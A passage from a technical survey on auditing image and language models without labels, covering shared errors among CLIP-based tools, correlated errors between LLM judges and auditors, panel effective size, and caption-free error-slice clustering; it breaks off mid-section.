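All four models rank the keywords in the same order within each class, which is good evidence that "man" and "bamboo forest" are not just quirks of CLIP. The absolute scores agree less well. "Face" scores slightly negative with CLIP but positive with the other three, and its BLIP-2 score is above the threshold of 1.0 that Kim and colleagues use with CLIP. Changing the scorer would therefore require a new threshold.

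The test provides little evidence about shared errors, because it rescores a fixed list of words. A property that CLIP can't represent would probably never have reached the list. The paper's separate comparison of five captioners comes closer to testing for shared errors, but LLaVA also uses a CLIP encoder. The flaws it tested also involved large backgrounds and the difference between men and women, which CLIP handles well. A stronger test would plant a flaw involving a property that CLIP is known to represent badly, such as the direction a bird faces, and replace both the captioner and the scorer.

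In one part of the paper, CLIP has a third role, as the audited model. Kim and colleagues used its ResNet-50 version to classify ImageNet photographs and looked for patterns in the errors. The model predicted "bee" for a picture labelled "fly", which had the caption "a bee on a yellow flower". It predicted "wild boar" for a picture labelled "pig", which had a caption about a wild boar in the forest. Kim and colleagues concluded that the labels were wrong.

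They may be right about these pictures, since ImageNet does contain wrong labels, but the caption is weak evidence that these labels are wrong. If CLIP tends to represent certain flies as bees, a captioner built on CLIP will tend to call them bees too, and a correct label will look like a mistake. This might help explain why El Kayouhi and colleagues could not confirm that B2T finds labelling errors. Somebody who knows insects should look at such pictures before anyone changes the labels.

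Using CLIP to pick test images can cause a similar problem. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) used CLIP to find images that matched a description of a suspected failure, then measured the audited model's accuracy on them. Taking the images most similar to the description was unreliable, so the researchers tried several versions of the method. The last one scores each image by how much better it fits the description than the class name alone. Even this version could fail if CLIP and the audited model have trouble with the same images, because the test would then contain mostly clear, easy examples and hide a real failure.

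### Texts that CLIP confuses

CLIP's errors are easier to find from outside the model. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a method that searches for pairs of sentences that mean different things but have almost the same CLIP vector. A system that relies on that vector will probably get at least one of the two sentences wrong, so MultiMon can find likely failures without anyone knowing the correct output for either sentence.

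MultiMon compares all pairs of sentences in a collection of captions. It keeps the 150 pairs with the highest similarity under CLIP's text encoder, considering only pairs whose similarity is below 0.7 under DistilRoBERTa, an encoder trained only on text. GPT-4 then reads these pairs, describes the general patterns and writes new pairs for each pattern. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

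GPT-4 found 14 patterns across two collections, including negation, number, spatial relations and the difference between "a few" and "many". At least half of the new pairs succeeded for 12 of the patterns, and at least three-quarters succeeded for 7. Claude v1.3 found 11 patterns and GPT-3.5 found 8.

Researchers already knew about some of these weaknesses, so the language models might have reproduced them from their training data. Tong and colleagues tested this by prompting the models for patterns without providing any pairs. The models produced only 2 of the 14 patterns, and their descriptions led to successful new pairs only 29.3% of the time. Most of the findings therefore seem to come from the pairs.

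The researchers also checked whether a similar vector leads to a wrong picture. They gave four image generators 100 of MultiMon's pairs and 100 comparison pairs, which came from the same procedure but started from random sentences. They then labelled the images without knowing which method had produced each pair. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with about 20% of the comparison pairs.

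An audit like this can find errors in CLIP because neither DistilRoBERTa nor GPT-4 uses CLIP to process the sentences. It can't find a pair that DistilRoBERTa also rates as similar. Tong and colleagues set the similarity threshold low, at 0.7, to avoid near-duplicates, but this also excludes many real confusions.

Different encoders can share weaknesses. The researchers tried 27 inputs from their own figures on two generators with other text encoders, and about 70% still produced wrong images on each generator. The researchers had picked these inputs to illustrate failures, so that rate probably overstates how often CLIP's errors carry over.

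MultiMon also found eight patterns in T5, one of the other encoders. The paper describes two of these, ambiguous pronouns and differences in time, as unique to T5. But the list for CLIP also includes differences in time, which succeeded in 100% of cases when tested on sentences about driving. Of the two, only ambiguous pronouns look like a weakness that CLIP doesn't have.

### Images that CLIP confuses

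*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applies the same idea to pictures. It searches ImageNet and a collection of web images for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, which was trained without text. The researchers identified the visible difference in each pair by eye and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

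A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing between two options gives 25%. Most of the models from 2023 scored below that, including LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4V and Gemini did better, but GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people, who answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. (If that figure counts single questions, people would get about 92% of the pairs, which hardly changes the comparison.)

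A model that answers "left" for both dogs gets half of the questions right but none of the pairs. Repeating an answer within pairs could explain why a model scores below chance, and we would expect this repetition if the model's encoder barely distinguishes the two pictures.

High similarity in CLIP doesn't by itself prove that the encoder is at fault. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found that in SigLIP and SigLIP2, two later encoders, many same-class image pairs are less similar than some pairs from different classes. The paper describes this as normal for a general encoder, since images can resemble each other in many ways besides their class. The MMVP researchers' manual inspection and questions therefore matter more than the 0.95 similarity threshold.

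They also grouped the differences into nine types, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested ten versions of CLIP and similar encoders on 15 pairs of each type. OpenAI's two ViT-L/14 models matched both images to the right descriptions in about 20% of the pairs. Their scores were low partly because the search had used a ViT-L/14 model to select difficult pairs. The other encoders scored between 23% and 39%, which is a fairer measure of how common the weakness is.

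*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger models and more data help with only two of the nine types, colour and the state of an object. That is hard to establish with 15 pairs per type. Raising the resolution of OpenAI's model lowered its score on colour from 53% to 20% and raised its score on viewpoint from 13% to 33%, so single results are weak evidence.

Models built on CLIP may inherit these errors. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the correlation between CLIP's scores and the model's own scores on the nine types was above 0.7. But with only nine points, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. The scores could also be correlated because some types of question are hard for every model.

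In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers rebuilt LLaVA with a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 features. Increasing the share of DINOv2 features improved the model's answers to MMVP's questions until the share reached about 75%, but it also made the model worse at following instructions. Supplying both sets of features side by side instead of averaging them avoided most of that decline. Changing the encoder changed the errors, which is direct evidence that the encoder caused some of them.

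These results are for models from 2023, and current models are much better at describing pictures in general. But GPT-5 still did worse on relations than on the presence of objects on the UniHall benchmark. That benchmark doesn't separate the encoder's errors from the language model's, so it can't show how many errors come from a shared encoder.

### Judging answers without a key

When labels are unavailable, many audits use a language model to judge the audited model's answers. For answers about images, the accuracy of recent judges varies a lot. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested them on a benchmark, translated into 25 languages, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. GPT-5 averaged 81.3%, Qwen3-VL-32B 68.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B 62.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each judge's English score was within about a point of its average, so translation is not the main difficulty.

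Even GPT-5 was therefore wrong on nearly one pair in five. Random mistakes at that rate could be tolerable in an audit, but mistakes are much more harmful if the judge makes them in cases the audited model also gets wrong.

The risk is greatest when a model judges its own answers. Language models used as judges can favour their own writing, a tendency called self-preference. Researchers disagree about how to interpret it, since a strong model may choose its own answers more often because they are better.

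The share of choices alone can't settle this. Suppose a model's own answer really is the better one in 70% of pairs, and compare two judges:

| | Impartial judge | Biased judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right when its own answer is better | 80% | 90% |
| Right when the other answer is better | 80% | 60% |
| Chooses its own answer | 62% | 75% |
| Right overall | 80% | 81% |

The biased judge is slightly more accurate overall because its own answers are usually better in this example. A developer choosing a judge by overall accuracy would pick it. But it is clearly worse for an audit, because when the other answer is better, it still accepts its own 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the impartial judge.

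So both sides can be partly right, since most of a model's preference for its own answers may be justified while the rest may hide the errors that an audit should find. Measuring the harmful part requires knowing which answer is better without asking the judge. Math problems and programs with tests work well for this because a computer can check the answers. Human ratings work less well if the raters also prefer a fluent answer to a correct one.

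Using a judge from another company removes self-preference in the narrow sense, but the judge may still adopt the audited model's conclusion. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested this on a simulated six-step supply chain. An agent at each step filed a report, and the experiment introduced a single fault at one of the first five steps. An auditor had to name the step where the fault entered. The agents were GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, and the main auditor was a Qwen3 model.

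When the agents were GPT-4.1 mini, none of them named the right step in 5,875 cases. The auditor found the right step in only 4.1% of these cases when it read the agents' reports, but in 60.3% when it read the original documents. Guessing among the five possible steps would have been right in 20%.

Arslan then deleted only the clause in the reports that gave the agent's suspected origin of the fault, and accuracy in these cases rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. The deletion also helped two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when the agents were wrong. But when an agent had named the right step, the deletion lowered the main auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

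The overall effect depends on how often the agents are right:

change in accuracy = P(wrong) × gain when wrong − P(right) × loss when right

With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents, no agent named the right step in about 27% of cases. The gain was 26.7 points in those cases and the loss was 9.0 points in the other 73% or so, so the two nearly cancel out overall.

This experiment suggests a precaution for any audit without labels, although it did not test self-preference, since the auditor and the agents were different models. The auditor could answer from the original input alone before seeing the audited model's answer. This would keep that answer from influencing the auditor's own, but it would not prevent a mistake that both models would make independently.

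The auditor raised no accusations in 7,996 fault-free cases where every agent stayed silent. Arslan takes this as a sign that it rarely starts an accusation by itself, but silence was the right answer in those cases because there was no fault to find. A more telling result is that the auditor blamed an innocent step in 34.4% of fault-free cases where one kind of agent raised a false alarm, and in 62.6% where the other kind did.

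### Ways to reveal a shared error

A different encoder can reveal a shared error, as MultiMon and MMVP show, but only if it does not make the same error. It helps to apply the new encoder to the images before captioning them, because once ClipCap has given two images the same caption, a model that reads only the captions cannot tell the images apart.

Changing the input can reveal errors even when the auditor can't judge the answer. If a developer mirrors a photograph of a dog, the answer to "left or right?" should change. If the audited model answers "left" both times, at least one answer is wrong, and a short program can detect this by comparing the two words. However, the test misses consistent errors. A model that always confuses left and right gets both answers wrong but still passes, because its answers differ.

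A calculation can replace the auditor's perception for some properties. The average brightness of the pixels shows whether a photograph is dark, whatever a captioner writes about it. A program can also read the compression settings from an image file or run code that the audited model wrote. Somebody has to decide what to calculate, so this method is better for testing a suspected failure than for finding one that nobody has thought of.

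The developer can use trusted labels to look for shared errors without first suspecting a particular one, by having people check a random sample of the answers that the auditor accepted. Checking only the flagged answers would never uncover a shared error, because the auditor doesn't flag errors it fails to recognise. If 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong answer.

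It will contain only about three on average, though, which is enough to show that the auditor misses errors but rarely enough to show what those errors have in common. The developer might then look for similar inputs, preferably with an encoder other than the auditor's, and label more of those. The people who check the answers also need to work from the original images, because if they correct labels that a model has suggested, they may accept its mistakes, much as Arslan's auditor did.

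## How much does a second, different auditor add?

A developer who distrusts one auditor can run a second one that uses a different captioner or a language model from a different company, then combine the findings. The second auditor is useful only if it finds failures the first one misses.

Suppose each auditor misses a given failure with probability p, and their misses have correlation q (0 if the misses are independent, 1 if the auditors always miss the same failures). Then

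both miss = p² + q × p × (1 − p)

When p is 0.2, two independent auditors both miss 4% of failures, while two auditors with a q of 0.5 both miss 12%. The second auditor therefore catches 80% of the first one's misses if it is independent, but only 40% if q is 0.5. In general, it catches a fraction (1 − p)(1 − q) of those misses.

Most of the evidence about q comes from language models that answer test questions or judge answers. Auditors that search for failures may behave differently, although they are often built on the same models.

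### Why raw agreement misleads

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that the obvious measure of similarity between two models, how often they are both right or both wrong, mostly reflects their accuracy. If errors are independent, two models with 90% accuracy agree in this sense on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), while two models with 50% accuracy agree on only 50%.

Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

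k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and both are wrong on 6%. They agree on 92% of questions and would agree on 82% by chance, so k is 0.56. Two models with 50% accuracy and the same k would agree on only 78%, so they would look much less alike by raw agreement. When the two models have equal accuracy, k equals the correlation q.

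In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret k for two equally accurate models as the share of questions on which one copies the other's result (right or wrong), assuming it answers the rest independently. When the models' accuracies differ, k is harder to interpret because it can't reach 1, and it is always 0 if one model makes no errors. Estimates of k are also noisy. In simulations with 400 questions and a true k of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, and it was wider for very accurate models.

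Two auditors could miss the same real failures but report different false ones, so an audit may need two estimates of how correlated their errors are instead of one pooled estimate. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) recommends estimating the correlation separately for each true state, which here means once for real failures and once for failures that don't exist.

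Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, change error consistency in two ways. Their measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. Two models that give an option 49% and 51% are nearly identical, even though their top answers differ. For multiple-choice questions with m options,

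observed = average over questions of Σ P₁(option) × P₂(option)

expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities, the sum runs over the options, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. CAPA then combines the two figures in the same way as k. Klein and colleagues say their warnings about error consistency apply to this measure too.

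### Judges favour models that share their mistakes

Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. The judges had no answer key. The researchers calculated CAPA from multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of these higher scores were deserved, because a good judge resembles other good models. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

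This extends the earlier findings on self-preference to models from other companies. A judge without an answer key will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so the effect doesn't require favouritism. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 18 models from six families, where judges that depend more strongly on each other are more likely to approve too much.

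Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more similar as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Average similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to prevent it.

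Their last experiment tested weak-to-strong training, in which a small model that has already learned a task labels the training data for a larger model. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model gained more when the two were less alike (similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy). On average, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small model's 79.2%.

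To find out where the gain came from, Goel and colleagues also trained the larger model on correct labels. They then looked at the test questions that this version got wrong and the small model got right. The version trained on the small model's labels answered 42.2% of these questions correctly. The researchers attribute this to knowledge that only the small model had, although some of it could be ordinary variation between two training runs.

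None of these experiments establishes that similarity is the cause. Testing that would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025; a different team from B2T's) uses a simpler measure. It counts how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. The data come from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face, and the table includes the paper's estimates of what raises the rate.

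| | HELM | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Matching wrong answers expected by chance | 33% | 12.7% |
| Matching wrong answers observed | 60% | 42.3% |
| Increase if the developer is the same | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if the architecture is the same | no data | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

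On HELM, accuracy matters much more than the developer. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer or an architecture matters somewhat more. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More accurate models again had more correlated errors, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A developer who chooses a second auditor only because it comes from a different company could end up with nearly the same model as the first.

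These rates can't replace q in the formula for joint misses, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. They are more relevant to false hypotheses. Two auditors that make the same false claim seem to confirm each other, while different false claims give the developer a reason to check.

The chance level is also rather favorable to the conclusion because it assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, while test writers often include one that many people would choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how strongly each question attracts a particular wrong answer. Without such a correction, a high rate may be due to the questions as much as to the models. On a test of Colombian law, for example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)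 found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Does a different developer help?

More recent studies also find that models' errors correlate, but they differ on how much it helps to use a model from another developer. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check labels for online products. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. The table shows the average correlation between two judges' errors.

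| Study | Same family or developer | Different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SynthAVE | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

SynthAVE's 21 judges seem to include the same models with different prompts, which would help explain its larger gap. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear effect of model family when models estimated rough quantities.

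Some evidence suggests that the correlation between models rises with capability. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs. Five small open models, which were right on 66% of pairs on average, had a correlation of 0.20.

Wrong labels could account for part of this difference. When a label is wrong, two judges that both give the right answer appear to make the same mistake. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and the judges' real mistakes are independent. Two judges that score 92% would then have an apparent correlation of about 0.3, while two that score 66% would have one of about 0.02. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, their estimate rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this for the small open models, where wrong labels matter least.

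*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) seems to contradict the trend, but it isn't strong evidence against it. Among 12 models answering trick questions about everyday situations, the weaker open models had the most similar failures, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the most distinctive. However, the study measures how often two models both fail, without correcting for accuracy, and weak models will often fail together just because they fail a lot.

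Forecasting errors appear even more strongly correlated. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. But if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, much of this correlation is automatic, because every model's error includes the same outcome. If the outcomes were coin flips and the forecasts varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the errors would still correlate at 0.86.

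For choosing a second auditor, the most useful result may be that strong and weak models make different mistakes. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' data. (Two judges with such different accuracies can't be perfectly correlated, but the maximum here would be about 0.5.) When two auditors have different miss rates, a and b,

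both miss = a × b + q × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose the first auditor misses 20% of failures. Adding a second that also misses 20%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, reduces the share of failures both miss to 12%. Adding instead a much weaker and probably cheaper auditor that misses 50%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.07 with the first's, reduces that share to 11.4%.

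### How much is a panel's agreement worth?

Some developers use a panel of models instead of a pair. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation q, the effective panel size is

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × q)

A panel's effective size is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. Nine judges whose errors have a correlation q of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges, and adding more judges cannot raise the effective size above 1/q, which is 2 here.

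Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, but their average correlation of 0.39 gives it an effective size of 2.18 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% predicted for independent judges. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective size to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it from 2.18 to 1.94.

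Ambiguity in the items explains little of the shortfall. Some of those shared errors may be legitimate differences of opinion, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli picked items with a wide range of human disagreement. But the effective size was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

The panel was barely better than its best member on that dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and clearly worse on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). SynthAVE's 21 judges had an effective size of only about 2.6, yet the panel did better than every individual judge. A panel's effective size therefore doesn't determine whether it is worth using. Hossain and colleagues make the same point. Their three frontier judges from different companies had an effective size of only 1.41 but were right on 93.3% of pairs by majority vote,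 while a larger group of frontier judges combined with small open models had an effective size of 3.83 and an accuracy of 91.5%.

The correlation matters more when someone uses the votes as evidence. If ten judges each assess 100 examples, their correlated votes are not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counts every vote separately with one that counts each example once. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, only the test that counted every vote found a significant difference.

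### Pooling findings instead of voting

An audit can keep every failure that any auditor reports, instead of choosing one answer by vote. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

If three independent auditors each have a 40% chance of finding a certain failure, there is a 78% chance that at least one finds it and a 35% chance that at least two do. Majority voting would therefore make the audit worse than a single auditor at finding failures that are hard to detect.

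Pooling also collects every auditor's false hypotheses, so each hypothesis needs to be checked against the data. In the law study, nobody could have picked the best answer from the 15 models without the answer key. An audit with labelled images has an advantage, since a person can look for images with the supposed property and measure the error rate on them directly. The developer should count agreement between auditors as weak support at most.

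The same reasoning applies to combining captioners inside one auditor, which the B2T paper suggested after its five captioners found different keywords. Suppose two captioners each mention a property in 30% of the images that have it (r) and in 2% of the others (f). Each captioner alone preserves r − f, or 0.28, of the true gap. If the audit counts a property as present when either captioner mentions it, the figures change as follows.

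| Correlation between the captioners | Mentions when present | Mentions when absent | r − f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 51% | 4% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 40.5% | 3% | 0.375 |
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 0.28 |

So a correlated captioner still helps, but about half as much. Ten captions from a single captioner are probably closer to the bottom row, because they all share that model's vocabulary and tendencies. Chan and colleagues' experiment fits this, since merging ten BLIP captions improved coverage only modestly.

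### Misses with a common cause

Engineers faced a similar problem with backup systems long before language models. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a standard model of such failures from reliability engineering to AI auditors. With probability g, some common cause makes every auditor miss the failure. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability r. For n auditors,

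all miss = g + (1 − g) × rⁿ

A common cause might be a CLIP encoder that every captioner uses, or a decision to give all the auditors captions instead of images. Adding auditors shrinks the second term but leaves g unchanged. The share of one auditor's misses that come from a common cause, g/p, is called the beta factor.

For the running example, where p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, g is 11.1% and r is 10%. But the same p and q could arise without any common cause if some failures are harder to find than others. The last column of the table assumes that each failure has its own miss probability, drawn from a smooth (beta) distribution with the same p and q.

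| Auditors | All miss, if independent | All miss, common cause | All miss, varying difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| 9 | almost 0% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

A third auditor adds almost nothing in the common-cause case, but more auditors keep helping if difficulty varies. A test with two auditors can't distinguish these cases, because their figures match until the third row. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and say that measuring the floor requires at least three auditors.

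One estimate based on Kohli's result is that up to 46% of misses could have a common cause in a panel of auditors from several companies, assuming that each auditor misses 10% of faults. The expected share in IEC 61508, an engineering standard, is about 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems of different designs. The comparison is only suggestive, because Kohli's judges were classifying sentences and 46% is the highest value consistent with the data. Whenever g is large, though, one auditor without the shared component can still be worth more than any number of auditors with it.

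### Measuring overlap on real cases

A developer can measure q directly by giving both auditors the same cases with known answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes this for hospitals that want a language model to check doctors' diagnoses. In its invented example of 1,000 cases, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

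The correlation between the doctor's errors and the model's is only about 0.10, so the overlap is less serious than it sounds. The model is right in 84% of the cases the doctor gets wrong, compared with 92.5% if their errors were independent. The ratio to chance can look large whenever errors are rare, so the developer should also calculate how many of the first reader's errors the second reader catches.

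With 15 shared errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model whose rate of shared errors is more than 1.2 times the rate expected by chance, and reviewing more cases if the interval includes that limit. This rule is so demanding that a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. With 1,000 cases, the hospital would expect about seven shared errors by chance but could accept the model only if it observed two or fewer.

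For an auditor that searches for failures, each known failure counts as one case, so the sample is usually much smaller. SliceLens's benchmark has 42 error slices. If two auditors each miss 20% of them, the number missed by both will average 1.7 if the auditors are independent and 5 if q is 0.5. One run could easily give three shared misses, which would do little to distinguish these two possibilities. With Domino's 1,235 test cases, the averages would be 49 and 148.

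The two auditors should also work separately. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first, in an analysis of 58 cases. Two auditors with independent blind spots could lose that independence if one reads the other's report before writing its own.

### Can the overlap reveal what both auditors missed?

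The overlap between two auditors' findings can also help estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark.

Suppose one auditor finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first auditor found 10 of the second one's 15, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all failures, its 20 findings suggest a total of 30:

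estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the auditors found 25 different failures out of an estimated total of about 30, so about 5 remain unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total has a standard error of about 3.

False hypotheses increase the estimate because they lengthen a list, usually without adding to the overlap. The estimate also increases if the same failure appears as "bamboo" on one list and "forest" on the other, and nobody notices the match.

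The method also assumes that the auditors' misses are independent. A positive correlation increases the overlap between their lists, which makes each auditor look more thorough than it is and the estimated total too low. If the real total were 40, for example, the correlation would be only about 0.26, but 15 failures would remain unseen, three times the number estimated.

Stronger correlation can make the estimate nearly worthless. In the running example with 100 real failures, each auditor finds 80, and 72 of those are the same. The estimated total is 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89. The auditors found 88 between them, so the developer would conclude that only one failure is left, when 12 are.

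Under the common-cause model, the estimate misses about 11 of the 100 failures because they are invisible to both auditors. The method correctly estimates the other 89. A failure that neither auditor can express, such as one that depends on an unrecorded camera trace, never appears on either list, so adding a thousand such failures would not change the estimate.

A third auditor could expose some of the correlation, because the developer could check whether failures on two of the lists are unusually likely to appear on the third. But if all three auditors depend on captions, a failure that no caption mentions will still be missing from every list. To count such failures, the developer needs an auditor that can detect them another way, such as by grouping images without using text.

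## What can clustering without captions find?

Caption-free clustering can group failures even when every captioner leaves out the property they share. It gives each image a position in a numerical space and looks for regions where errors are dense. The shared property needs a name only when the findings are written up for a reader.

### A search for regions of high error

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, take the positions from the audited model's last hidden layer, the numbers from which it calculates its answer. Their method, Spotlight, places a ball in this space. Each image gets a weight, which is 1 at the ball's centre μ and falls to 0 at its edge:

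kᵢ = max(1 − τ × |xᵢ − μ|², 0)

Here xᵢ is the position of image i, and a larger τ makes the ball smaller. Spotlight moves and resizes the ball to maximise the weighted average loss

Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ

where ℓᵢ, the loss on image i, is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The weights must add up to a minimum total, or the ball would shrink onto the single worst image. d'Eon and colleagues set this minimum at 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. To find another group, Spotlight lowers the loss of the images it has already covered and searches again.

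For a classifier that predicts gender from faces, the five groups Spotlight found were mostly side views, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The dataset's age and race labels, which Spotlight did not have, confirmed the pattern. The individual images with the highest loss had no common theme.

Looking for a whole region of errors also filters out isolated wrong labels. When a model classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, almost all the reviews with the highest loss were mislabelled. One called a CD "a waste of money" but had a rating of four or five stars. Spotlight's first group instead consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained on English sentences, consistently classified as negative.

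d'Eon and colleagues also tried ordinary clustering that ignores the loss. On three of four datasets, Spotlight's first group had a higher average loss than any cluster, and on the fourth, two smaller clusters did worse. A method that searches for high loss ought to win this comparison, and the result doesn't show that the groups mean anything to a person.

### Counting neighbours instead of measuring distances

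A ball fits some groups poorly. Photographs of a head turning from left to right might form a long curve in the space, where each picture is close to the next but the two ends are far apart. A ball large enough to hold both ends would also include many unrelated images.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, therefore use only the information about which images are near neighbours. Their method, MCSD, embeds the validation images with CLIP and links each one to its ten nearest neighbours, so that qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the ten nearest to image i and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice S is

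compactness(S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ qᵢⱼ

where |S| is the number of images in the slice and the sum runs over all pairs inside it. This is the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that also belong to the slice. The maximum is 10, and a random 5% of the images would score about 0.5.

Yu and colleagues checked the measure on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Compactness rose every time they narrowed a group by hair colour or gender. Variance, which depends on distances, should fall as a group becomes less mixed, but it sometimes rose. It was 36.2 for all blond people and 39.6 for blond men.

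MCSD then gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that maximise

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

The weights can add up to at most 5% of the dataset for validation sets of under 5,000 images, and 1% for larger ones. A standard optimisation program finds the weights, and the images with the highest weights form the slice.

The number λ sets how much compactness counts relative to error. Each image adds its own loss to the slice's score, plus λ for every link (in either direction) with another image in the slice. With λ at 1, a badly misclassified image with a loss of 3 and no links adds 3. A correctly classified image with a loss of 0.1 and four links adds 4.1, so MCSD prioritizes the correctly classified image.

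The effect is easy to see on blond people in CelebA, whom the audited classifier recognises 76.4% of the time:

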